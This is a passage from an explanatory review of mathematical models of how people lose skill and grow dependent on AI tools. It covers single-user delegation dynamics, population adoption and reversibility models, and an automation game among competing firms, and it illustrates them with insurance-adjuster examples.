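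The saddle's position shows where many users will end up. An adjuster with skill below 0.5 and delegation above 1/3 cannot escape dependence on the AI system. She keeps delegating more because the system is better than she is, and at that level of delegation decay stops her skill from reaching 0.5. An adjuster with skill above 0.5 and delegation below 1/3 avoids dependence, because she keeps delegating less and gets enough practice to keep her skill above 0.5. The saddle's position alone does not settle the outcome when skill and delegation are both below these values or both above them. The basin boundary runs through these two regions, rising from the corner where both quantities are 0, through the saddle, to the corner where both are 1.

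Huang and Vishnoi prove that this picture is complete. They solve the equations for every point where both rates are zero, and then rule out endless cycles. Under a suitable measure of area, a patch of users with similar starting points always shrinks as the users move, whereas a cycle would enclose a patch that kept its size. Every path must therefore settle at one of the points where both rates are zero. They also show that a user who starts with less skill and more delegation than another never ends up with more skill or less delegation than the other. Each skill level therefore has a single cut-off for delegation, and the cut-off never falls as skill rises.

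### A worked example

Take AI skill 0.5, $\Delta$ = 2 and $\kappa$ = 3, and an adjuster who starts with skill 0.4 and delegates 30 per cent of her claims. Her first rates of change are

$$\dot\theta = 0.4 \times 0.6 \times [\,0.7 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4\,] = 0.043$$

$$\dot p = 3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times [\,0.36 - 0.25\,] = 0.069$$

She is getting better at the job and delegating more of it. Following both equations in small steps gives this path:

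| Time | Skill | Delegation | Loss on her actual output | Loss if the AI failed that day | Loss if she had never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

She ends up delegating everything and loses her skill. This outcome is settled after about half a time unit, when her delegation passes 1/3 and her skill is still at 0.42. But her skill keeps rising for more than a time unit after that, so a manager who tested it at time 1 would be reassured.

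Output figures would also reassure the manager. The loss on her actual work never rises above its starting level, and it ends lower because the AI system's loss of 0.25 is below her original 0.33. But the loss she would suffer if the AI failed has almost doubled. The manager also cannot see the last column, which shows the real harm.

Small differences in the starting point can lead to very different outcomes. An adjuster with the same skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 20 per cent of her claims reaches full skill and stops using the AI system, while one who starts at 25 per cent ends up like the adjuster in the table.

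### What better AI does

Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI system's skill never raises the basin boundary, so it can only enlarge the set of starting points that lead to low skill. With AI skill 0.8 instead of 0.5, an adjuster with skill 0.4 who delegates 5 per cent of her claims will end up delegating all of them. They also prove that every starting point lies on the boundary for some level of AI skill. A skilled enough AI system will therefore lead any user who delegates at all to delegate everything, however expert she is.

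Faster decay lowers the boundary for everyone. Faster adjustment lowers it for users who are worse than the AI system, since they abandon practice sooner, but raises it for users who are better, since they drop the AI system sooner.

Another theorem shows that a user who starts out less skilled than the AI system does better at first than an identical person without AI, but always permanently loses this advantage eventually. This happens no later than when the other person's skill reaches the AI system's. The adjuster in the table loses her advantage after about a quarter of a time unit. For someone with a starting skill of 0.4, the advantage can last at most 0.7 time units with AI skill 0.5, 5.1 with AI skill 0.8 and 21.7 with AI skill 0.95. An evaluation of a very good AI system could therefore run for years and show only benefits.

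Better AI leads more users to delegate everything, but it also makes each one's eventual loss smaller, as long as the AI keeps working. A user who delegates everything permanently takes on the AI system's loss, which is 0.25 when AI skill is 0.5 but only 0.04 when it is 0.8. In the high-skill basin, the gap between the AI user and the person without AI shrinks to zero.

### Variations on the model

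Huang and Vishnoi changed their assumptions one at a time to see whether two outcomes would still occur. Both occurred in every case, but the evidence ranges from exact proof to simulation of selected cases.

| Variation | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance varies between tasks | The original equations hold, with one "effective" AI skill | Proved |
| The user misjudges the AI's skill | The original equations hold, with the skill the user believes in | Proved |
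| The user learns from AI output | The low-skill outcome rises above its old level | Rise proved, two outcomes simulated |
| AI skill improves over time | The boundary moves down as the AI improves | Reasoned for slow improvement, otherwise simulated |
| Errors count more or less heavily | The saddle moves | Saddle derived, two outcomes simulated |
| The user compares performance with random error | The switch between outcomes stays sharp | Simulated |
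| The task needs two skills | The boundary becomes a surface | Simulated |
| AI output depends partly on the user's skill | The boundary changes shape | Simulated |

The result for uneven performance is exact, but it depends on the strong assumption that the adjuster delegates claims at random. Suppose the AI system has skill 0.9 on half of the claims and 0.1 on the other half. Its average loss is 0.41, which gives it an effective skill of 0.36, so it is less tempting than a steady system with skill 0.5. If the adjuster learns which half the system is good at and delegates only those claims, its effective skill is 0.9.

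She also gets no practice when the AI system fails. In two other models, people do learn from failures. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), periodic AI failures strengthen human capability. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers who are less skilled than the AI and stay fully engaged close a share of the skill gap in each period. That share is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the chance that the AI works, so it is about 25 times larger for an AI that works half the time than for one that works 99 per cent of the time. People who use a very reliable system therefore have few chances to learn, which supports Huang and Vishnoi's conclusion more for reliable AI than for less reliable AI.

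Overestimating the AI can do the same harm as using better AI, without the benefit. If the system's skill is 0.5 but the adjuster believes it is 0.8, the saddle moves to delegation 0.11, while her output on delegated claims does not improve. Such a mistake is plausible, since *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found that tasks can feel shorter with AI because they take less effort. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, the user never corrects her belief, but a real adjuster might.

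When users learn from the AI's output, full delegation leaves them with skill

$$\theta_{\text{low}} = \frac{\beta\,\theta_a}{\beta+\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that learning. With $\beta$ = $\Delta$ = 2 and AI skill 0.5, the adjuster keeps a skill of 0.25. She can never exceed the AI system this way, and a user who is already better than it gets pulled down towards its level.

It is still unclear how strong this learning is and whether disuse causes lasting decline at all. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites a trial in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test of understanding, but those who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions preserved their learning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators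 improved students' skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that early AI studies have not established a decline that persists once people stop using AI. In its own model, AI can help or harm ability, and in some conditions ability rises and falls in a repeating cycle, a pattern that Huang and Vishnoi's equations rule out.

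Letting the AI improve changes the model's results more than any other variation. Huang and Vishnoi let AI skill climb towards 1 and conclude that the outcome still depends on the starting point. However, their equations imply that the high-skill outcome is temporary, though it can last a long time. A skilled user cuts her delegation only while the AI system is worse than she is, and its remaining flaws vanish too quickly for her delegation to reach zero. The little she still delegates keeps her skill just short of perfect. Eventually the AI system overtakes her, and her delegation rises until she delegates everything.

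### A user who looks ahead

The adjuster in these equations responds only to present performance. A natural objection is that a sensible person would foresee the loss of skill and hold back. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, test this with a decision-maker who foresees everything and chooses how intensively a worker uses AI. The worker's output is

$$y = (1-u)\,S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u .$$

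Here $u$ is AI use, from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the worker's skill. $\alpha$ is the help AI gives regardless of skill, $\beta$ is the help that grows with skill (a different quantity from Huang and Vishnoi's $\beta$), and $\gamma$ reduces the value of each additional unit of use. Skill drifts towards $\bar S(1-u)$, where $\bar S$ is the worker's potential, so more AI use always lowers long-run skill.

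Foresight reduces AI use but does not always prevent a loss of productivity. The gains come immediately and the losses come later, so a decision-maker who discounts the future at an ordinary rate may knowingly choose a path that leaves the worker less productive than before. If workers choose for themselves and care only about output, they are still no worse off over their whole careers than without AI, because they could have refused it. This is not guaranteed when a manager with a shorter time horizon chooses for them.

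Even when workers have foresight, their starting skill can determine which of two levels they end up at. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers have a potential of 5 and expertise takes about a decade to build. Those who start with skill below 1.67 end at zero, and those who start above it reach their full potential. Two outcomes are possible only when $\beta$ is below 1 and the feedback is strong enough. Low-skill workers then gain most from AI, use it most and lose the most practice.

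If $\beta$ is above 1, AI helps skilled workers more. Someone who uses it heavily loses skill, finds it less useful and cuts back, so all workers with the same potential converge on one outcome. Huang and Vishnoi's variations do not include this case. Even where AI output depends on the user's skill, their users come to rely more on the AI when it is better than they are and less when it is worse. Whether an office faces two outcomes could therefore depend on whether its juniors or its experienced adjusters use the AI more, which the office can observe.

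In Aouad and colleagues' model, people choose how much effort to put in. Greater AI assistance can reduce long-run productivity because people put in less effort and build less skill. A lasting split between skilled and unskilled users appears when the model combines changing skill with unreliable AI and differences in how well people judge its output. Aouad and colleagues also find that most of their results hold for users who look ahead.

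### Whether practice can beat the AI

Huang and Vishnoi also assume that anyone who practises enough approaches a skill of 1, the best possible performance, and so overtakes any AI system that is less than perfect. The high-skill outcome depends on this. To see how much, suppose that practice can take the adjuster only as far as a ceiling $c$, and replace $(1-\theta)$ in the practice term with $(c-\theta)$. The saddle then lies at

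$$p = \frac{c-\theta_a}{c-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}.$$

With AI skill 0.5 and $\Delta$ = 2, lowering the ceiling on the adjuster's skill from 1 to 0.6 moves the saddle from delegation 0.33 to 0.09. If the ceiling is no higher than the AI system's skill, there is no saddle. The AI system outperforms the adjuster however much she practises, so she keeps delegating more, and every starting point with some delegation leads to full delegation.

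This is easily the more fragile of the two assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi allow loss to include time and effort as well as accuracy, and an adjuster who needs twenty minutes for a claim will not match a system that needs seconds, even if her decisions are slightly better. Their two-outcome result therefore fits tasks in which a practised person still does better than the AI when accuracy, time and effort are all counted, and fewer tasks will meet that condition as AI improves.

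The theorem about gains that turn into losses does not hold when the condition fails. Caosun and Aral similarly find that full automation raises long-run output if the AI alone produces more than the worker's potential, and lowers it otherwise. Dependency grows in both cases. For example, suppose an AI system has skill 0.8 and an adjuster's skill can reach at most 0.6. Her lowest possible loss without AI is 0.16 and the AI system's loss is 0.04, so handing over all her claims permanently cuts the loss by 0.12. But if the AI system fails after her skill has gone, the loss jumps from 0.04 to 1, whereas it would have risen only to 0.16 if she had kept in practice.

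## Modelling how reliance spreads and whether it can be reversed

The adjuster in the single-user equations compares only her own work with the AI system's, but real adjusters also watch their colleagues. If someone at the next desk uses the AI system to clear her files by noon, others will try it, and their skill will start to fade as well. Two papers from autumn 2026 present closely related, independently developed models of how this process spreads through a population. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) is from October, and *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) is from November.

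Both models can be bistable. Either few people use AI and skill is high, or nearly everyone uses it and skill is low.

### The rules of the two models

Each simulated person works either alone or with AI at any given time. The models therefore track adoption, $x$, which is the share of people who use AI, and not how much of their work each person delegates. In Lambiotte's notation, the payoffs are

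$$\pi_{\text{alone}} = s, \qquad \pi_{\text{AI}} = b - c\,x .$$

People who work alone receive a payoff equal to their skill, $s$, which runs from 0 to 1. The benefit $b$ is the value of AI-assisted work when hardly anyone else uses AI, on a scale where an expert's work is worth 1. The last term represents crowding. AI-assisted texts and designs tend to resemble one another, so where originality is valued, each is worth less as more people use AI. Frigerio and colleagues use more general payoffs, which reduce to these in the example below.

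Skill grows with practice and fades without it:

$$\dot s = \lambda_H\,(1-s)\ \text{ when working alone}, \qquad \dot s = -\lambda_A\,s\ \text{ when using AI}.$$

About once per time unit, each person looks at one randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person switches with probability

$$P = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{colleague}} - \pi_{\text{own}}),$$

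where $\beta$ sets how much payoffs matter. (Frigerio and colleagues use an S-shaped curve instead of this straight line.) Suppose $b$ = 0.6, $\beta$ = 0.8 and there is no crowding. An adjuster who uses AI earns 0.6, and she sees a colleague with skill 0.9 working by hand. She copies him with probability 0.62. But she copies only his way of working. If her own skill has faded to 0.1, she now earns 0.1.

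People also occasionally switch at random, which the modellers call exploration. Without it, a population in which everyone works the same way could never change, because there would be nobody different to copy.

### What averaging costs

A mean-field model replaces the simulated individuals with equations for their averages. In Frigerio and colleagues' version, adoption changes at the rate

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,\big[\,b - c\,x - s_{\text{alone}}\,\big] + m\,(1-2x).$$

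The bracketed term is the payoff of AI-assisted work minus the mean skill of the people now working alone. The factor $x(1-x)$ is there because copying needs two people who work differently, and $m$ is the rate of random switching.

The simplest way to complete the model is to assume that people who work alone have the same mean skill as everyone else. Mean skill settles at $1-x$, so with $c$ = 0.25 the bracket becomes $b - 1 + 0.75\,x$. Adoption reinforces itself, because each ten-point rise adds 0.075 to AI's advantage. This model has two possible outcomes for any benefit between 0.33 and 0.92.

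The assumption has an odd consequence, though. An adjuster who has never touched the AI system loses skill because her colleagues use it. Once each simulated person has a skill of their own, those working alone are more skilled than average, since they are the ones who have been practising. The gap between the two groups is approximately

$$s_{\text{alone}} - s_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho},$$

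where $\rho$ is the rate at which skill adapts divided by the rate at which people switch. In the example $\rho$ is about 1, so the gap is 0.5. If half the population uses AI, mean skill is 0.5, but people working alone average 0.75 and AI users 0.25. AI-assisted work therefore has to beat 0.75 to keep spreading.

In general, the mean skill of people working alone is $1 - x/(1+\rho)$, which changes the bracket to

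$$b - 1 + \Big(\frac{1}{1+\rho} - c\Big)\,x .$$

Setting $\rho$ = 1 lowers the coefficient of $x$ from 0.75 to 0.25, so the reinforcing feedback is a third as strong. Two outcomes are then possible only for benefits between about 0.79 and 0.96. Simulations of up to 4,000 people come closer to these limits as the population grows.

Averaging skill can make reversible dependence look like lock-in. For example, when the benefit is 0.6 and nearly everyone uses AI, crowding reduces the payoff of AI-assisted work to about 0.35. The averaged model gives the few remaining non-users almost no skill, so nobody has reason to copy them and the population stays dependent. When the model tracks individual skills, the non-users' skill averages about 0.5, and others start to copy them and stop using AI.

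The approximation is good when people switch often, because everyone's skill reflects a similar mix of practice and disuse. Whether they switch often enough depends on how fast skill fades. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a decay curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies and found half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. Using a half-life of 50 days, Frigerio and colleagues calculate that $\rho$ is about 0.014 if people choose again every day, and around 1 if their choices last for several months. A simulation of an office that reviews its software once a year therefore needs to represent each person separately.

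Averaging can also understate the danger. In the averaged equations of *The enrichment paradox*, a fully skilled population resists small disturbances until the ratio of AI to human capability reaches 1. In the paper's simulation of individuals, skill collapses at a ratio of about 0.85, because chance fluctuations carry people over the basin boundary one at a time.

Averaged equations can also predict a sudden jump where the simulation shows a gradual change. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who solve a task alone, accept an AI answer unchecked or check it. Accepting becomes more attractive as more colleagues visibly do so. The averaged equation allows abrupt tipping and hysteresis when this social pull is strong. In the simulation, checking fell smoothly from 29 per cent of decisions to 0.2 per cent as the pull increased. There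 was no hysteresis, since populations that started with low and high trust in AI reached the same outcome. A modeller who finds a tipping point in averaged equations should check that it still appears when the people differ from one another.

### When a population adopts AI and when it goes back

Lambiotte's main case leaves out crowding and makes exploration very rare, so skill loss is the only feedback. Skill grows and decays at a rate of 0.2 per time unit, so $\rho$ = 0.4.

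In a population of experts with a single AI user, each expert earns 1 and the AI user earns $b$. An expert is more likely to copy the AI user than the AI user is to copy an expert only if $b$ is above 1, so experts adopt AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work.

Going back to independent work is harder because the first person to try it has no skill. Lambiotte calls a lone non-user in a dependent population a holdout. After a time $t$ without AI, a holdout has skill $1-e^{-\lambda_H t}$. Meanwhile, the holdout may give up and return to AI, or an AI user may copy the holdout and become a new one, also starting with no skill. Independent work spreads if each holdout wins over more than one person on average before giving up.

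Let $\bar s$ be a holdout's skill averaged over the time spent holding out, and $T$ the expected length of that time. With one revision per time unit, the copying rule gives

$$\text{times giving up} = \tfrac{T}{2}\,[1+\beta(b-\bar s)] = 1, \qquad \text{people won over} = \tfrac{T}{2}\,[1+\beta(\bar s-b)].$$

The first expression equals 1 because giving up ends the attempt. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of people each holdout wins over:

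$$R = \frac{1+\beta(\bar s-b)}{1+\beta(b-\bar s)} .$$

$R$ is above 1 exactly when $\bar s$ is above $b$. The population therefore goes back only if holdouts' work, averaged over their time as holdouts, does better than AI-assisted work.

The return threshold would be roughly 0.29 if payoffs hardly affected copying. Holdouts would then give up at a rate of 0.5 while learning at a rate of 0.2, so their average skill would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29. With $\beta$ = 0.8, the least skilled tend to give up first, which raises the threshold to 0.32. Each holdout wins over about 1.3 people at $b$ = 0.2, so independent work spreads, but only about 0.57 at $b$ = 0.6, so it dies out. Lambiotte checked the threshold by placing 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 unskilled AI users, and the chance of a return disappeared between benefits of 0.30 and 0.34.

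So when $b$ is between 0.32 and 1, experts stay independent and a dependent population stays dependent. At $b$ = 0.6, everyone in the dependent population earns 0.6. They could all earn 1, but no one can reach that alone without first earning very little.

If skill never faded, both thresholds would be 1. Skill loss lowers the return threshold but leaves the adoption threshold at 1. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a related theorem for financial markets. Within a defined class of models, the tipping point and the recovery point differ only if traders lose skill. The paper also notes that in models outside that class, other slow-moving quantities, such as the state of firms' balance sheets, can create a gap between the two points.

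The two models disagree about the effect of faster skill loss. In the market model of *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, it widens the gap. In Lambiotte's model, it leaves both thresholds unchanged, although doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The models probably differ because Lambiotte's dependent population has already lost all its skill, so the speed of loss no longer matters. The market model accounts for how long heavy AI use lasted, so faster loss leaves less skill at the end of that period.

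In Lambiotte's model, faster skill loss does lower the tipping point for a population between the two extremes. When $b$ = 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the tipping point is 71 per cent adoption if skill fades at a rate of 0.1, 59 per cent at 0.2 and 48 per cent at 0.4.

The return threshold in Lambiotte's model depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that beginners learn fastest. In *The enrichment paradox*, learning instead builds on existing skill, at a rate proportional to $(s+0.01)(1-s)$ for someone who practises full-time. With the same rate constant, getting from no skill to half skill takes 6.6 times as long as in Lambiotte's model. Using this rule in Lambiotte's model would lower the return threshold from 0.32 to below 0.01, making it practically impossible to go back. The more realistic rule probably varies by job. An adjuster who is out of practice may relearn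 quickly, but someone who never learned to read a policy has no skill to build on.

The other assumption is that people copy others without considering their own skill. An AI user who knew how much skill she had lost, and cared only about this week's output, would never copy someone who still worked without it. Someone who planned ahead might retrain even when the threshold implies no return to unaided work. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if people weighed what they would earn after switching.

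When $b$ is above 1, AI beats the best that practice can achieve, and only one outcome is possible, as in the single-user model.

### Equal averages, opposite outcomes

Suppose a large insurer has 1,000 adjusters, of whom 700 use AI, and the benefit of AI-assisted work is 0.6. Exactly 600 adjusters are fully skilled and the other 400 have no skill. This describes two very different firms:

- At the first, all 300 non-users are skilled, as are 300 of the AI users.
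- At the second, only 60 of the non-users are skilled, and the other 540 skilled adjusters use AI.

The two firms have the same AI adoption and mean skill, but in Lambiotte's simulations, populations like the first return to independent work, while those like the second end with everyone using AI. An AI user at the first firm who looks at a colleague working by hand sees someone earning 1, whereas at the second she usually sees someone earning nothing. The second firm's experts bring their skill with them if they return to independent work, but it fades every week until then. A unit of skill held by a non-user has about three times as much influence on the outcome as one held by an AI user.

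Lambiotte measured how well different summaries of a run's starting point predict its outcome. The table gives the percentage of runs predicted correctly for each summary.

| Benefit, $\rho$, starting adoption | Always guess the commoner outcome | Overall mean skill | Mean skill of each group | Mean and spread in each group | Benchmark from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 60% | 55.0 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
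| 0.6, 0.4, 70% | 71.4 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 80% | 94.4 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| 0.75, 0.4, 42% | 82.2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 96.5 |
| 0.75, 1, 57% | 77.5 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |

The benchmark predicts whichever outcome was more common in other runs from the same starting point, so its accuracy is roughly the highest that any method could reach, given the role of chance. Equations that track the mean and spread of skill in each group do about as well, without any fitting. High scores can be misleading. In the third row, predictions based on mean skill are right 96.6 per cent of the time, but always guessing "everyone ends up using AI" is right 94.4 per cent of the time.

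Variation in skill matters because the least skilled non-users take up AI first. When they do, the average skill of the remaining non-users rises, which makes working without AI look better. Equations that track only the average skill of users and non-users leave out this effect, so they predict lock-in too often.

For an auditor, the lesson is to test the unaided skill of users and non-users separately.

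### A temporary advantage

A dependent population at $b$ = 0.6 stays dependent, but experts would not have started using AI at that benefit. Lambiotte therefore tested whether a temporary advantage could make them dependent. For example, a software company might offer insurers a steep discount, then end it.

This experiment needs exploration so that the experts have some AI users to copy. When 2 per cent of revisions are exploratory, the range of benefits with two lasting outcomes shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. The benefit starts at 0.6, which is still within this range, and the population starts with high skill and only about 3 per cent of people using AI. The benefit then rises temporarily to 1.2 before returning to 0.6.

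If the advantage lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed at high adoption. At 16 time units 30 per cent did, and at 17 all did. If people reconsider once a week, the threshold is about 16 weeks. Lambiotte counted a population as locked in if most people still used AI 400 time units later, or nearly eight years on the weekly scale. Skills in this model adapt over about five weeks, so 400 time units is long enough to rule out that people were just slow to stop using AI.

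During the discount, the few AI users earn more than the experts, and others copy them. At first the newcomers keep most of their skill, so a short discount does little harm. Later, anyone who goes back to working by hand earns too little for others to copy them, even though AI-assisted work is again worth only 0.6.

The critical duration falls as skill fades faster, from 37 time units at an erosion rate of 0.05 to 21 at 0.1, 16 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.8. The main case uses a rate of 0.2, which with weekly revisions implies a half-life of only three and a half weeks. Krakauer's 48-day half-life corresponds to a rate of 0.1, so 21 weeks would be the better figure. If people reconsidered once a month, the same 48-day half-life would give a critical duration of about a year, assuming that relearning stayed at 0.2 per time unit. The 16-week figure is therefore an illustration and not a safe limit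 for a trial period.

When only 0.5 per cent of revisions are exploratory, fewer people use AI at the start, adoption takes longer to grow, and the critical duration rises to about 24 time units.

Lambiotte also raised the benefit steadily from 0.1 to 1.2, held it there, and lowered it again. When the rise took about two years on the weekly scale, adoption passed one half only when the benefit reached 1.11, and fell back below one half only when the benefit had dropped to 0.19. The true two-outcome range is narrower, from 0.48 to 0.82. Much of the apparent hysteresis was delay, so a modeller who changes conditions this quickly will overstate how hard it is to reverse adoption.

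### Lock-in or polarised skills

Both studies find that lock-in weakens when people stick with their choices for longer. Holdouts have more time to relearn, and people who work alone stay well ahead of the average, but the same persistence also splits the population.

Frigerio and colleagues show this with three populations in which 40 per cent of people use AI and mean skill is 0.6. Their formula for the spread of skill is approximately

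$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = x(1-x)\,\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.08 and nearly everyone is close to 0.6. When $\rho$ is 3, the standard deviation is 0.42 and most people are either near full skill or near none. The first population has no experts left, but everyone could do a passable job without AI. The second has experts who could keep essential work going and train others, but many people in it could do very little without AI.

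A policy that changes how often people switch between manual and AI-assisted work would therefore ease one problem and worsen the other. For instance, rotating an office's adjusters every week would keep their skills similar. But if the rotation were voluntary and people still copied one another, the feedback behind collective lock-in would stay close to full strength. Fixed manual and AI teams would weaken that feedback but leave the AI team unable to work without AI. A compulsory rota would avoid the trade-off by setting adoption directly, but neither model includes one.

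Frigerio and colleagues let users keep a minimum level of skill while using AI, for example because the software makes them attempt the task first. Raising this minimum weakens the feedback and narrows the gap between the two groups, and a high enough minimum leaves only one outcome. Lambiotte finds a similar weakening when the user's own skill improves AI-assisted work. In a version with crowding and exploration, the range of benefits with two outcomes shrinks from a width of 0.24 to 0.05 as skill improves the work more.

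### Why more diverse AI output can make return harder

Frigerio and colleagues derive crowding from the overlap between people's work. Each piece of work falls into one of many categories of idea, and its author loses $\omega$ if a randomly chosen competitor's work falls into the same category. If human work is spread evenly over all the categories, the crowding strength is $c = \omega d$, where $d$ measures how much more concentrated AI-assisted work is than human work. If there are so many categories that human ideas almost never coincide, $d$ is 1/8 when AI-assisted work is spread evenly over 8 categories and 1/20 when it is spread evenly over 20.

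With $\omega$ = 2 and $\rho$ = 1, going from 8 ideas to 20 lowers $c$ from 0.25 to 0.10. The benefit at which a population tips into high adoption barely changes, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the benefit below which it returns to low adoption drops from 0.79 to 0.65.

The effect is lopsided because crowding hurts only when many people use AI. An early adopter has few similar competitors, so more varied output changes little for them. Once a population depends on AI, sameness is one of the main reasons to try working without it, and more varied output removes that reason. Lambiotte's version gives the same result in simpler form, with a return threshold of 0.32 + $c$ and an adoption threshold that stays at 1.

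Frigerio and colleagues do not conclude that AI output should be less diverse, because they hold everything else fixed and more varied output would probably also be more useful. The mechanism matters most in work such as advertising or design. A claims office gains nothing from originality, and customers with similar claims should get similar decisions. Its crowding term is therefore close to zero, so the mechanism does almost nothing to limit its dependence on AI.

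### What colleagues can see

In both population models, anyone can observe anyone else. Biswas tested whether it matters who observes whom, using a model in which people learn how much to trust AI but never lose skill. Overreliance, which measures how often people accept flawed answers unchecked and how bad those answers are, was almost the same in randomly connected networks as in networks with a few very well-connected people. In both, it was 0.30 to 0.31 when people learned only from one another's results, and rose to about 0.51 when they could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked and took this as a cue.

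Well-connected people did matter when they passed on opinions instead of results. If they were the most cautious members of the network, overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

Biswas also compared ways of restoring checking in a population where visible unchecked use had reduced it to 4 per cent of decisions. Reducing the effort of checking to a quarter raised the rate only to 12 per cent, because seeing colleagues skip checks still influenced people. Weakening that influence by 40 per cent raised the rate to 17 per cent. When colleagues could also see one another checking, and this influenced them strongly, almost everyone checked. Recovery was only partial when the influence was weaker. The claims office could try making checks visible at little expense by displaying how many drafts each team has checked, though adjusters might then open files only to raise the count.

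## Modelling commercial incentives

In the population models, the modeller picks a value for $b$, the benefit of AI-assisted work. In a company, that benefit depends on wages, the price of the AI system, what rivals do and the cost of having someone check the output. People often call these factors together competitive pressure. To simulate it, a modeller needs payoffs, which are the amounts a firm gains or loses by handing one more task to AI.

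### The automation game

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) provides a simple set of payoffs. Each of $N$ identical firms chooses once what share $\alpha$ of its tasks to automate. A task costs $w$ if a person does it and $c$ if AI does it, so automation saves $s = w - c$. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so the cost of integrating the next one, $k\alpha$, rises with the share already automated.

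Lay-offs also reduce sales. Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on the sector's product, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction $\eta$ of their wages from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)\,w$$

from the sector's sales. All firms sell the same quantity at the same price, so they share this loss equally, and the firm that automated the task bears only $\ell/N$ of it.

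A firm keeps automating until the next task would save no more than it costs that firm. Firms that decided together would count the whole loss in sales. The two rates are

$$\alpha_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k},$$

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. The gap between them is $\ell(1-1/N)/k$.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so each automated task saves 0.7. If workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 per cent of lost wages, each automated task reduces demand by 0.35. With $k$ = 1 and five firms, each firm bears 0.07 of that loss and automates 63 per cent of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would automate 35 per cent.

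The next table shows one firm's change in profit per task, compared with a sector where nobody automates.

| | Its four rivals automate 35% | Its four rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| The firm automates 63% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Automating 63 per cent earns a firm 0.039 more whatever its rivals do, so all five do it and earn 0.022 each, when they could have earned 0.061. Their workers also lose income. The firms know all this in advance, but automating is still the most profitable choice for each of them.

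| Firms | AI cost | Each firm automates | Joint optimum | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 53% | 35% | 18 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 68% | 35% | 33 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 83% | 55% | 28 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 43% | 15% | 28 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 13% | 0% | 13 |

A single rival produces half of the largest possible gap of 35 points. With competition switched off, as in the first row, delegation falls to 35 per cent, so more than half of the automation in the main example would occur without competition.

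Cheaper AI raises both rates by the same amount once the joint optimum is above zero, so the gap stays at 28 points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that better AI widens the gap, but their result comes from AI producing more per task than a person does. A firm that automates more can then take market share from its rivals. If each task initially brings in 1.2 and AI produces 20 per cent more than a person, each of the five firms automates about 76 per cent of its tasks. The joint optimum stays at 35 per cent because the firms can't all gain market share from one another.

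In the basic game, a firm that refuses to automate keeps all its customers, so the game cannot represent the hammer maker who must buy robots or close. A simulation of that pressure has to let customers move to cheaper rivals and let firms go out of business.

The demand loss $\ell$ also needs a realistic spending share. Insurance staff spend very little of their pay on insurance. If they spend 2 per cent, $\ell$ is 0.014, and five insurers automate about 70 per cent against a joint optimum of 69. A spending share of one half suits a whole economy better than one sector, but a whole economy has far more than five firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that lay-offs in one sector reduce spending in others, an effect their single-sector model leaves out. If people who lose their jobs move to better-paid ones, $\eta$ is above 1 and firms automate too little instead of too much.

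Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, as evidence that firms are heading this way. But the distinctive sign of their mechanism would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and they say too few workers have been displaced so far to test for this.

### From jobs to authority

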